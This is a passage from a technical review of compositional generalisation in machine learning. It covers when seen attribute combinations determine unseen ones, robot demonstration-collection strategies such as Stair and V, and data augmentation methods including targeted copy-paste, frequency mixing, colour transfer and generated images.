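because $(a_1+b_2)-(a_2+b_2)+(a_2+b_3)=a_1+b_3$. In the same way, a green circle is a green square minus a red square plus a red circle, and a blue square is a blue circle minus a red circle plus a red square. With all nine representations in hand, one can build a classifier that gets the unseen combinations right. Uselis and colleagues proved that this works for any $n$ with $k=2$, provided that the vectors for different values point in independent directions. That proviso fails when an attribute has more values than the representation has room for.

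The theorem requires only two combinations per value, but its proof uses a particular set of six that form a ring, each sharing a colour or a shape with the next: red circle, red square, green square, green triangle, blue triangle, blue circle, and back to red circle. The proof also treats the equations for these combinations as independent, but adding and subtracting them alternately gives zero, so any one follows from the other five. The conclusion still holds, and five of the combinations are enough.

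The seen cells must be connected, however. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. The first two colours occur only with the first two shapes, and the last two colours only with the last two shapes. Every value occurs in two combinations, as the theorem requires. But adding any vector $t$ to the first two colours and subtracting it from the first two shapes changes no seen representation, while it shifts the representation of the first colour with the third shape by $t$. The training data therefore do not determine the representations of any of the eight unseen cells.

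One can check a dataset for this problem by drawing a line between each colour and shape that appear together. The seen combinations determine the rest only if the lines join all the values into one network. *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2021) uses the same condition for filling in tables whose entries are products instead of sums. The condition also agrees with Mahajan and colleagues' result that no method can go beyond the combinations that sums of seen ones can reach. The problem can easily arise in practice. If two radio laboratories each record their own transmitters on their own channels, their pooled data form two separate blocks. A single transmitter recorded on one channel from each laboratory would join them.

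The theorem applies to the classifier on top and assumes that the representation is additive. In the same study, networks trained from scratch developed an additive representation only when trained on more than three quarters of the combinations. Collecting two combinations per value is therefore realistic only if the representation comes from elsewhere, and the representations of large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINO are only partly additive.

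### Sixteen combinations out of 1,024

In robotics, setting up each new combination takes physical work. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, studied robots that learn by imitation. A person or a script steers the robot through a task, and a network learns to reproduce the movements from camera images. The attributes are properties of the surroundings, such as object type or table height. They measured effort by the number of attribute changes, so swapping one fork for another counts as one change, and swapping the fork and raising the table counts as two. They compared the following strategies with a baseline called No Variation, which records everything in one fixed setting.

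- Complete records every combination.
- Random draws an entirely new combination each time.
- Diagonal changes every attribute each time, always to values that have not appeared before.
- L starts from a base combination and varies one attribute at a time, with all the others at their base values.
- Stair also changes one attribute at a time, but keeps each change and continues from there.

The names Diagonal, L and Stair match the patterns of cells that each strategy collects. In the grid for two attributes with four values each, D, L and S mark those cells.

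| | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork 1 | D, L, S | L | L | L |
| Fork 2 | L, S | D, S | | |
| Fork 3 | L | S | D, S | |
| Fork 4 | L | | S | D, S |

L and Stair each fill seven cells, and both connect all the attribute values. Stair is the ring from the theorem without its one redundant cell. Diagonal fills four cells that share no attribute values, so even an additive model could not use them to work out the other cells.

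With five attributes of four values each, L and Stair need 16 of the 1,024 combinations, one for the base and one for each of the 15 other values. An additive model needs at least this many because it has one unknown for the base and one for each of those values. *Compositional Generative Modeling from Decentralized Data* (2026) treats a minimum of this kind as a strict lower bound on the coverage needed for generalisation. Diagonal covers every value with four combinations.

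Gao and colleagues count 20 changes each for L, Stair and Diagonal. Setting up the first scene takes five. L and Stair then need 15 single changes, while Diagonal needs three more complete resets of five changes each. In practice L needs four extra changes, because moving on to the next attribute means undoing the last one. Random covers only four combinations in 20 changes, and those will usually miss some of the values.

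In simulation, Gao and colleagues gave each attribute ten values and had the robot pick up and place an object or open a door. When two attributes varied, L, Stair and Diagonal generally beat Random and came close to Complete with 20 scene changes, where Complete needs 100. Varying only one of the two attributes was not enough for most pairs. When all five attributes varied, Complete would have needed 100,000 demonstrations, and only Stair clearly beat Random. Stair was also the only strategy that improved much when demonstrations doubled from 500 to 1,000 without more scene changes.

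Stair probably outperforms L because most attribute values appear in several different settings. Under L, at most one attribute at a time differs from its base value, so the network never learns what a new fork looks like on a new table. The algebra of additive models doesn't explain the advantage, because both patterns contain just enough cells for such a model.

Gao and colleagues then tested a real robot arm that had to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. The attributes were the type and position of the fork, the type of container, and the height and texture of the table. They recorded 160 demonstrations each for L, Stair and No Variation. L and Stair each had 16 combinations, with ten demonstrations per combination. They also trained some of the networks on BridgeData V2, a large collection of earlier robot demonstrations. They tested the robot on 90 unseen combinations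 in the original kitchen, nine for each pair of attributes, and then in two kitchens where it had never worked.

| Demonstrations from the first kitchen | With BridgeData V2? | Unseen pairs, same kitchen | New kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Variation | Yes | 22/90 | 1/40 |
| L | No | 28/90 | 11/40 |
| L | Yes | 59/90 | 24/40 |
| Stair | No | Not tested | 0/40 |
| Stair | Yes | Not tested | 31/40 |

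Varied demonstrations combined with the earlier data succeeded on 59 of 90 unseen pairs, compared with 28 for varied demonstrations without the earlier data and 22 for the earlier data with unvaried demonstrations. In the new kitchens, Stair with the earlier data reached a 77.5% success rate. Those kitchens had their own counter surfaces, lighting and clutter, so the test mixes unseen combinations with unseen values and measures practical usefulness more than recombination. Stair's advantage over L there was seven trials out of 40.

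Varying some attributes can also make the robot more sensitive to an attribute that stays constant. Without BridgeData V2, the robots trained on L or Stair each succeeded in 9 of 15 trials when unfamiliar objects lay nearby, whereas the one trained without variation succeeded in all 15. Gao and colleagues suspect that the varied demonstrations introduced new accidental correlations. With BridgeData V2 added, all three robots succeeded in all 15 trials.

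### Pairs that don't recombine

The 59 successes were spread very unevenly. Combining the type of fork with any other attribute gave 8 successes out of 9, but combining the position of the fork with the height of the table gave only 2 out of 9. Position and height both change the grasp, so an unseen pair requires a movement that the robot has never made. Gao and colleagues conclude that attributes which affect the physical motion may need more exhaustive coverage, while attributes that mainly change the picture recombine more easily.

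Image datasets have difficult pairs too. Camposampiero and colleagues found that shape and size, the pair on which most networks failed in dSprites, was hard for almost every architecture on all the datasets that had both attributes. In Shapes3D, unseen combinations of the object's size with its colour or with the wall's colour were much easier. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel* (2026) describes a robot data collection scheme that relies entirely on recombination. Shadow direction worked as an attribute, but the position and direction of a light source did not recombine reliably. The paper advises testing each pair before fixing the list of attributes, because the rest of the collection plan depends on the pairs recombining. If a pair fails, either the training set has to include the missing combinations or the two attributes have to be merged into one.

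With three or more attributes, a compromise between L and Complete is to collect every pair of values but not every combination. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, tested this on a simulated robot that had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. A set of 16 tasks can contain every object-container, object-button and container-button pair exactly once. If the values of each attribute are numbered from 0 to 3, one such set combines each object and container with the button whose number is the sum of theirs, minus 4 if the sum is 4 or more.

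The robot trained on such a set succeeded in 78.2% of trials on the 48 unseen tasks. A robot trained on all 64 tasks, with the same total number of demonstrations, succeeded in 78.6%. When demonstrations were scarce, the 16-task set did better than the full set because it included more demonstrations of each task. Each unseen task shares two of its three values with some training task, so the similarity index from the first section is $c=2$, the easier kind of test.

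Wang and colleagues also sampled training sets of different sizes in which every value appeared at least once. Success on unseen tasks was 0.8% after training on 4 tasks, 23.9% after 8 and 82.3% after 16. At a given size, success was higher on unseen tasks that had more of their pairs in the training set. Success levelled off at about 16 tasks without a special design, so the main benefit of the designed set is that it guarantees the pairs are included.

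Any four tasks that together contain all four values of every attribute form a Diagonal set. Diagonal worked well in Gao and colleagues' two-attribute simulations but failed almost completely here, probably because the attributes play different roles. Most attributes in the earlier simulations, such as the texture of the table, should not change the movement, so the network only had to learn to ignore them. Here each word of the instruction determines part of the movement, but in a Diagonal set any one word predicts the whole task, so the network can fit the training data without using the others.

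After sparse training, the robot failed mostly because it did not follow instructions correctly. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration per task raised success on unseen tasks from 0.4% to 54.7%, which suggests that the robot already had most of the skills it needed. In another set of tasks, the instruction left out one of the containers, and the robot had to infer it from the rule that no two objects may share a container. Wang and colleagues found that the training data for such tasks had to show how the values depend on one another, because variety in the individual values was not enough.

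### Spending more on neglected attributes

If a network relies on some words of an instruction more than others, a collector could aim the demonstrations at the words it neglects. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, developed a way to measure this. Their instructions follow the template "grasp the smallest red cube on the left of the table", with five attributes: verb, size, colour, object and place. For each pair of attributes, the measurement works as follows:

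1. Fine-tune a pretrained robot network on 300 demonstrations in which the two attributes always go together. For example, every blue object is a star and every red object is a cup.
2. Give it an instruction that breaks the link, such as "grasp the blue cup", in a scene that contains only a blue star and a red cup.
3. Record whether the robot reaches for the star, and so follows the colour, or for the cup, and so follows the object.
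4. Repeat this for 400 trials and compute the factor dominance rate, $(N_1-N_2)/(N_1+N_2)$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ count the trials in which the robot followed the first and the second attribute.

A rate of 0 means neither attribute dominates. For colour against object, the robot network π0.5 had a rate of 57.3%, so it followed the colour in about 79% of the trials where it followed one of the two. Pairs that include the verb need a different scene, where the robot can perform either the wrong action on the right object or the right action on the wrong object. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the videos and agreed with human judges on 88.7% of a sample of 80.

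Across six robot networks, the usual order from most to least dominant was colour, object, place, verb, size. Colour was more dominant than object, size and place in every network, but it exceeded the verb by only 1 to 7 points in five of the six. The exception to the usual order was OpenVLA-oft, in which place came last.

Qi and colleagues suggest that colour dominates because it is a conspicuous low-level feature that vision networks capture reliably, and because it often predicts the right action in large training sets. They did not test this. Del Río and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their transformer, which divides an image into small patches: one patch shows an object's colour, but showing its shape takes several. Size is harder still, because an object is "smallest" only relative to the others in the scene.

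Qi and colleagues then used the ranking to design a collection strategy called V. For a dominant attribute such as colour and a neglected one such as size, V collects the Stair pattern plus a column of cells with every colour at one fixed size, which makes nine cells in a four-by-four grid. With the extra cells, a colour occurs with up to three sizes instead of two, so the dominant attribute is a worse predictor of the neglected one. With more attributes, V adds a column for each of the two or three most neglected. Every comparison gave all strategies the same number of demonstrations and attribute changes, and strategies that needed fewer changes also collected some random combinations to make up the difference.

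On a real robot arm, V did best in all four comparisons. Each task had 16 possible instructions.

| Task | Attributes | Demonstrations | L (%) | Random (%) | V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bun into a steamer | Colour, place | 100 | 22.9 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Put a bun into a steamer | Colour, place | 200 | 37.5 | 47.9 | 64.6 |
| Add a seasoning to a pizza | Place, object | 100 | 35.4 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
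| Handle a cup | Verb, colour | 100 | 37.5 | 47.9 | 66.7 |

On the bun task, V did better with 100 demonstrations than the other two strategies with 200. It also beat Complete by a wide margin at 100, presumably because Complete has only about six demonstrations per instruction and V about eleven. Each success rate comes from 48 trials and covers all 16 instructions, including those in the training set. L's weak results contrast with Gao and colleagues' simulations, where L beat Random when two attributes varied. The attributes in those simulations described the surroundings, while here they are part of the instruction. Under L, an instruction with a yellow bun nearly always names the same basket, so the network may learn to ignore the word for the basket.

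In simulation, V matched or beat L and Random in most settings. It beat the best alternative by 10 points on colour and object, by 7 on colour and place, and by up to 15 when verb, colour and object all varied. With all five attributes, V did better with 400 demonstrations than the others did with 800. When the budget allowed only a few attribute changes, the three strategies gave nearly the same results.

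V should have helped most with size, the most neglected attribute, but on the pair of verb and size it reached 51% with π0.5 while Random reached 68%. In additional experiments on size with colour and size with verb, L did as well as V or better, and success was low under every strategy. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging relative size. If so, the ranking mixes two problems. A network may neglect an attribute because another one offers a shortcut or because the attribute is hard to perceive, and collecting different combinations can correct only the first problem.

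### Learning the attributes from another dataset

When the missing combinations are too rare or too expensive to collect, the network can learn the attributes from a different dataset in which they vary independently, then apply what it has learned to the original task. Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors*, tried this in the hardest case, where each object in the target dataset appears in only one colour during training.

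Their source dataset consists of computer-generated images of 50 simple silhouettes in 12 colours, with varying texture, lightness and background. Every combination occurs equally often, and such images cost little to make. An encoder turns each image into five separate vectors, one per attribute, and each classifier for the source data receives only the vector for its attribute. For the target data, they connect the object classifier to the shape vector and the colour classifier to the colour vector. They also tried a stricter version in which errors on the target data do not change the encoder, so the correlated target data cannot mix the attributes again.

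Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on seen combinations, then on unseen combinations, in percent. An answer counts as correct only if both the object and the colour are right.

| Training | Recoloured fruit | Simple 3D solids | Clothing | Animal silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate vectors, target data only | 100 / 2.9 | 100 / 2.2 | 92.7 / 1.8 | 95.2 / 0.8 |
| One shared vector, with source data | 100 / 1.1 | 100 / 0.3 | 85.5 / 0.2 | 94.2 / 0.3 |
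| Separate vectors, with source data | 99.7 / 27.3 | 99.9 / 3.2 | 76.4 / 8.3 | 90.0 / 7.0 |
| Same, encoder trained on source data only | 95.5 / 40.7 | 89.5 / 19.6 | 32.7 / 17.0 | 56.3 / 32.6 |

The source data did not help a network with one shared vector, so the extra images were useful only with separate representations. The strict version gave the highest unseen accuracy on every dataset but also lost the most seen accuracy. On the fruit, seen accuracy fell by 4.5 points and unseen accuracy rose by almost 38. On the photographs of clothing, which look least like the silhouettes, seen accuracy fell from 92.7% to 32.7% and unseen accuracy reached only 17.0%.

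Saranrittichai and colleagues also tried an independence penalty on the source data. It separated the attributes there, but this carried over poorly to the target data. On the animals, a linear classifier still identified the object from the colour vector 73% of the time, compared with 77% without the penalty and 46% in the strict version.

The method also needs someone to decide whether "apple" refers to shape or colour when every object in the target data has only one colour, because neither dataset contains that information. Once each object occurs with at least two colours, the network can learn the connection between name and attribute itself, but less accurately. On the fruit, accuracy on unseen combinations was 32.7% with a learned connection and 36.3% with one set by hand. Texture also identifies the fruit in those photographs, and in some runs the network connected the type of fruit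 to texture instead of shape.

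## What can data augmentation supply in place of real examples?

Data augmentation means making extra training examples by altering existing ones or generating new ones. For example, someone who has photographs of red squares and needs blue ones can recolour them. Augmentation usually costs far less than the collection strategies in the previous section, but it works only if whoever designs the alteration knows which properties can change without changing the right answer.

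### Four kinds of feature

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) sorts the features of an example by whether they predict the label in every domain and whether they vary between domains. In its main example, fixed cameras photograph wildlife, each camera is a domain and the label is the animal's species.

| | Predicts the species at any camera | Does not predict the species |
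|---|---|---|
| Varies between cameras | Helpful domain features: the habitat, such as savanna or forest | Misleading domain features: whether two or three trees are in view |
| Similar at all cameras | Object features: the animal's body | Noise: the direction the animal faces |

An image is then some function $f$ of all four kinds, $x=f(x_{\text{obj}},x_{\text{noise}},x_{\text{help}},x_{\text{mislead}})$. Gao and colleagues define three types of augmentation by which of the four they replace with random values, marked here with a prime:

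$$\begin{aligned}
\text{generic:}\quad & f(x_{\text{obj}},x'_{\text{noise}},x_{\text{help}},x_{\text{mislead}})\\
\text{domain-invariant:}\quad & f(x_{\text{obj}},x_{\text{noise}},x'_{\text{help}},x'_{\text{mislead}})\\
\text{targeted:}\quad & f(x_{\text{obj}},x_{\text{noise}},x_{\text{help}},x'_{\text{mislead}})
\end{aligned}$$

Mirroring every photograph is a generic augmentation. It gives the network more varied animals but leaves the trees behind them unchanged.

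Misleading features are unrelated to the label across all possible cameras, but they can correlate with it by coincidence in a small set of cameras. If the only camera facing three trees photographs mostly impalas, the trees predict an impala in that dataset. Taking more photographs with the same cameras preserves this correlation, so removing it requires either new cameras or altered backgrounds.

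Gao and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for a linear model with unlimited data from each of $D$ training domains. They measured excess error, which is how much a model's error in new domains exceeds that of the best possible linear model, and scaled it so that a model that ignores all domain features has an excess error of 1. Domain-invariant augmentation gives exactly 1, however many domains the training set covers. With no augmentation or generic augmentation, the excess error is at least $1-D/p$, where $p$ is the number of domain features and $D$ is smaller than $p$. With targeted augmentation, it falls roughly in proportion to $(\log D)/D$. With 250 training domains, five helpful and 500 misleading features, and ten times as much variance between domains as within each one, the formulas give an excess error of at least 0.50 without augmentation and at most 0.034 with targeted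 augmentation.

These results do not prove that randomising every domain feature is worse than doing nothing, because $1-D/p$ is only a lower bound. In a simulation with 5,000 examples, domain-invariant augmentation did better than no augmentation when there were few training domains and worse when there were many.

### Pasting animals and recolouring tissue

For the wildlife photographs, the targeted method is copy-paste. A program cuts the animal out along its outline and pastes it onto a background from another training camera that has photographed the same species. The program can therefore paste an African elephant onto another savanna but not onto a forest in Guatemala.

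The method for birdsong similarly pastes a call onto another recording from the same region, which keeps the habitat's typical insect noise, and then varies the signal to imitate different microphone settings. In a third dataset, Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in stained tissue from several hospitals. Each hospital's stain has a slightly different colour, so stain colour jitter randomly varies the colours of the two dyes without changing the shapes of the cells.

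Gao and colleagues tested each method on cameras, microphones or hospitals that were absent from training. On the tissue dataset, stain colour jitter reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the best general-purpose method. For the other two datasets, the table gives macro F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed and false identifications and weights rare and common species equally. They also tried a version of copy-paste that used any background.

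| Method | Wildlife, new cameras | Birdsong, new microphones |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Best general-purpose method | 33.3 | 31.8 |
| Copy-paste, any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Copy-paste, matching background | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Unselective pasting, which randomises the habitat, scored 1.8 points lower on wildlife and 4.1 lower on birdsong than the selective version, but it still beat no augmentation and every general-purpose method.

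Selective pasting only adds variety to pairings of species and camera that already occur. Unselective pasting creates the missing pairings, but it did worse because many of them are missing for a reason that still holds at new cameras. If the test had included elephants in unfamiliar habitats, unselective pasting might well have outperformed selective pasting. Designing an augmentation therefore requires deciding which correlations will last, as did the conditional penalty of Funke and colleagues.

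The test domains also had new values of an attribute, so these scores are only indirect evidence about new combinations of familiar values. The gains were smaller with a stronger starting network. When Gao and colleagues adapted CLIP, targeted augmentation added 2.0 points on wildlife and 1.1 on tissue.

An augmentation can help even if it never produces the missing combination. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) argues that augmentation changes which features are easy for a network to learn. Most photographs of cows contain grass, for example, so a network may learn to detect grass and memorise the few cows in deserts. Blurring the images weakens the fine texture of the grass more than the outline of the cow, which makes the cow the easier cue. In one of the paper's experiments, randomly moving only a misleading mark in each image by up to two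 pixels significantly improved test accuracy.

### Mixing the frequencies of two images

Copy-paste needs an outline of every animal, and stain colour jitter needs someone who understands the dyes. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers look for a method that works on any dataset. It relies on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests lie. The phases hold most of the outlines in a picture, while the amplitudes hold much of its overall colour, contrast and texture. The method works as follows:

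1. Take a labelled image $x_1$ and an image $x_2$ from another domain, and compute the amplitudes $A_1$ and $A_2$ and the phases of both.
2. Within a chosen range of frequencies, replace $A_1$ with $(1-\lambda)A_1+\lambda A_2$, where $\lambda$ is a random number that sets the strength of the mixture.
3. Rebuild an image from the mixed amplitudes and the phases of $x_1$.
4. Blend $x_1$ and $x_2$ pixel by pixel, and average the result with the rebuilt image to restore detail that step 3 blurs.

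The result keeps the label of $x_1$. A later version, *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), chooses a separate $\lambda$ for each frequency. It measures how much the network's error changes when that frequency's amplitude changes slightly, and mixes in more of the other image where the error is more sensitive. High sensitivity is meant to indicate that the network depends on the look of one domain.

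A strong reaction could also mean that the frequency carries real information about the label. To check, Wang and colleagues compared which frequencies mattered most for different images. As their idea predicts, these frequencies overlapped more between images of different classes from the same domain than between images of the same class from different domains. The difference was only 0.01 to 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

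The table gives scores in new domains, with macro F1 for wildlife and birdsong and accuracy for the other two. The galaxy pictures come from two telescopes whose images differ in resolution and colour.

| Version | Wildlife | Tissue | Birdsong | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Pixel blending only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| Frequency mixing only | 35.6 | 95.7 | 37.6 | 77.9 |
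| Both, with a fixed mask on low frequencies | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
| Both, guided by the network's reaction | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

Most of the gain comes from mixing amplitudes. The guidance adds between 0.3 and 2.9 points over a fixed mask, but makes each training step take nearly four times as long as in ordinary training. Pixel blending alone lowered performance by almost 22 points on the tissue, probably because it lays one set of cells over another and damages the shapes that reveal a tumour.

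D-GAP scores higher than the hand-designed methods did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison isn't fair. D-GAP's starting network reached 91.4% on the tissue without any augmentation, already above the 90.5% that stain colour jitter achieved from a different starting point. D-GAP also takes $x_2$ from unlabelled images of the test domain, so a radio laboratory could use it in the same way only if it already had unlabelled recordings from the new channel.

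### Borrowing the colours of another image

Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, use only the training set and one line of arithmetic. Their method, Colorist, picks another training image at random and gives the current image the same average and spread of red, green and blue. For each colour channel, a pixel value $x$ becomes

$$x'=(x-\mu_c)\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_c}+\mu_s,$$

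where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel in the current image, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are those of the other image. If the current image has mean 120 and spread 20 and the other has mean 180 and spread 30, a value of 150 becomes 225. Within a channel, brighter pixels stay brighter than darker ones, except for the roughly 2% of values that hit the limits of the scale. Shapes therefore survive almost exactly. Thirteen neural networks that learn to transfer style all altered the structure of medical images more.

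Doerrich and colleagues tested how often training should use such altered images by varying the share of recoloured batches from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. They used twelve medical datasets with familiar test data and seven with test data from new hospitals, microscopes or patient groups. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

| Recoloured batches | Familiar settings | New settings |
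|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.787 | 0.395 |
| 30% | 0.795 | 0.544 |
| 100% | 0.758 | 0.536 |

Recolouring about 30% of batches gave the best balance between performance in new settings and on familiar data. In new settings, almost any amount of recolouring gave the same large gain, and the small drop between 30% and 100% is within the variation between training runs. On familiar data, recolouring every batch gave a lower score than no augmentation, and on eight of the twelve datasets the score fell more than 0.02 below its best value. At 10%, the score on familiar data was 0.792. The researchers chose the 30% figure using test scores, which amounts to oracle selection, but this matters little because the curve is so flat.

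The benefit depends on whether colour is what changed. Colorist's largest gain over ordinary colour jitter, which shifts colours at random, came on a tissue dataset whose training and test slides had different stains. It scored 0.87, against 0.71 for jitter and 0.61 for no augmentation. On Camelyon17, jitter did slightly better than Colorist, with 0.94 against 0.93. On two sets of skin photographs, networks trained to diagnose light skin were tested on dark skin. Colorist raised the scores only from 0.36 to 0.40 and from 0.48 to 0.50. The second set has two classes, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. Colorist can only use colours that occur in the training images, but jitter, which can produce new ones, did no better on either set.

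### Recombining features inside the network

Editing an image is hard when the attribute has no simple recipe, as with "new" in "new castle". Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Imagining*, therefore recombine the internal features that a network computes from photographs. Their method, DeFA, extends a CLIP-based system that extracts one vector for the attribute, $v^a$, one for the object, $v^o$, and one for the pair. A small fusion network $F$ learns to predict the pair vector from the other two:

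$$v_{\text{pair}}=\alpha\,F(v^a,v^o)+(1-\alpha)(v^a+v^o),$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.8 or 0.9. In each training step, DeFA first checks the prediction against the real pair vectors of the photographs in the batch. It then combines every attribute vector in the batch with every object vector and trains the classifier on the results. A batch of 128 photographs gives 16,384 such combinations, including pairs that never occur in the data.

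The table shows what each part contributed on UT-Zappos, the shoe dataset.

| Version | AUC | Unseen accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No feature augmentation | 41.2 | 72.3 |
| Features added without a fusion network | 40.0 | 71.7 |
| Fusion network, no recombined pairs | 43.1 | 74.7 |
| Full method | 46.1 | 75.9 |

Simple addition was slightly worse than no augmentation. It assumes that a material looks the same on every type of shoe, which evidently isn't close enough to true for real shoes. The recombined pairs account for only 1.2 of the 3.6 points gained in accuracy on unseen pairs. Accuracy on the least frequent 80% of categories rose from 21.1% to 32.8%, so part of the improvement is on rare pairs.

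On the other two photograph datasets, MIT-States and C-GQA, DeFA had the highest AUC among the methods compared, but earlier systems matched or beat it on best unseen accuracy. When the candidates on C-GQA included every possible attribute-object pair, DeFA's AUC was only 4.1. The fusion network learns only from seen pairs how attributes and objects combine, so it is reliable on a new pair only if that pair's attribute and object combine in a similar way.

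### Can a generator draw a combination it never saw?

An image generator could in principle supply any missing picture. Many studies use generators trained on huge external collections, which makes it hard to tell whether an improvement comes from the generated images or from knowledge in those collections. Kua and Song (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* by training each generator only on the classifier's training set. They combined four kinds of generator with four classifiers on six datasets, adding up to eight generated images per real image.

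Adding generated images to the training set raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. Kua and Song explain this using a bound on the classifier's error with two opposing terms. Generated images enlarge the training set, which lowers the bound, but they also differ from real images, which raises it. The gain cannot exceed the gap between the classifier trained on real data and the best classifier of its type. On five of the six datasets, generators tended to help less when their images were easier to tell from real ones. The most accurate classifier gained least on the two datasets of small colour photographs. Ordinary augmentation, such as random crops and colour changes, achieved most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps and without training a generator.

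The best proportion of generated images is also unsettled. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that it varies by dataset, but stays near half when training also uses style transfer and random image edits. The paper measured robustness to corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones, so its figure doesn't contradict the 30% for recolouring in hospitals.

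The generators in Kua and Song's study received only a class label, so users could not request a particular new combination of attributes. Other researchers have trained generators on labelled attributes with some combinations withheld, then tested whether the models could produce those combinations.

Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, found that the type of generator affects how well it handles unseen combinations. They trained models on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile in CelebA portraits. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image through small continuous changes, drew a convincing unsmiling blond man, a combination absent from its training set. MaskGIT, which builds an image by choosing entries from a fixed codebook, produced a badly distorted face.

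To find the cause, Farid and colleagues changed one design choice at a time in experiments on simple shapes. Storing the images in codebook form did not matter, and neither did training the model to fill in hidden parts of an image. The large improvement came when the model predicted continuous numbers instead of codebook entries. The diffusion model also recombined attributes less reliably when the labels were coarse, such as "red" instead of an exact hue, and usually failed on some combinations when training randomly left out 10% of the labels. Labels in real datasets tend to be both coarse and incomplete.

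Even diffusion models need many combinations in their training data. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, the source of the previous section's coverage curve for colour and shape, also reports results for other pairs of attributes. The table shows how often generated images of unseen combinations had the right value of the harder attribute, averaged over six training runs.

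| Pair | Attribute scored | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | Colour | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2 | 50.5 | 72.3 |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

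The generators also struggled with size and shape, the pair on which most image classifiers failed in dSprites. Their failure on shape and count is partly a measurement problem, because they often drew touching objects, which the scoring program counted as one. In a separate test, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* varied the number of colours each shape occurred with. Accuracy on unseen pairs was about 40% with two colours per shape, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. Two colours per shape would be enough if the model's representation were additive, so these generators evidently do not learn an additive representation from sparse data.

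Generative models also do poorly on attribute values outside their training range. A model trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with radii only about four pixels above that range or two pixels below it. In a model that controlled four attributes, asking for a position outside the training range lowered accuracy on shape from 100% to 32%, even though the shapes were familiar.

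Scenes with several objects are harder. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained diffusion models on three tasks:

- drawing a sphere and a cube in given colours,
- drawing a given number of spheres in a given colour,
- placing a coloured sphere at a given angle from another.

Each task had 100 combinations, and the researchers withheld up to 80 of them from training. Accuracy on the withheld combinations fell as their number grew, least for the colours of two objects and most for the angles. Models confused similar colours, such as purple with red or blue, and drew one sphere too many or too few, but their errors on angles had no clear pattern. More training images helped, up to the largest set of 100,000. In a version with realistic objects, where some pairs of objects never appeared together in training, the models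 often drew only one of the two.

These three studies scored only the generated pictures, so we have to infer how useful such pictures are for training a classifier. For most pairs, the diffusion models became reliable at around 75% coverage, which is roughly where the classifiers trained by Uselis and colleagues passed 90% on unseen combinations without any generated images. A generator trained on the same incomplete data is therefore likely to fail in the same cases as the classifier it is meant to help. The exceptions are easy pairs such as colour and position, which the generator learned from a quarter of the combinations.

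A generator's external training data may include the missing combination, in which case using the generator is a way of collecting data. Kua and Song cite earlier studies in which real images retrieved from the generator's pretraining data worked as well as the generated ones or better. Large generators are also unreliable on complex requests. Jeong and colleagues note that text-to-image models exceed 80% accuracy on requests for one object but often fall below 50% on requests for several.

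### Attributes nobody can edit

All these methods need a way to change one attribute so that the right answer is still known. Colour is the easiest attribute to change because a formula can do it. Doerrich and colleagues state that their method cannot imitate differences in a scan's geometry, its resolution or the patient's anatomy. Rotating or blurring a scan can cover some of the differences in geometry and resolution, but turning one patient's anatomy into another's may also change the diagnosis.

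The problem is worse in robotics, where the label is a movement. A program could edit a video so that the table looks ten centimetres higher, but the recorded movement would still reach for the old height, and a robot trained on the edited example would learn to reach too low. For fork position and table height, the pair that recombined badly in the kitchen experiments, someone would have to demonstrate the missing grasps or compute them in a simulator that models the contact between gripper and fork. An image editor could change the table's texture without making the recorded movement wrong, but attributes that only change the picture already recombined fairly easily in those experiments.

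## Does a large pretrained model remove the problem?

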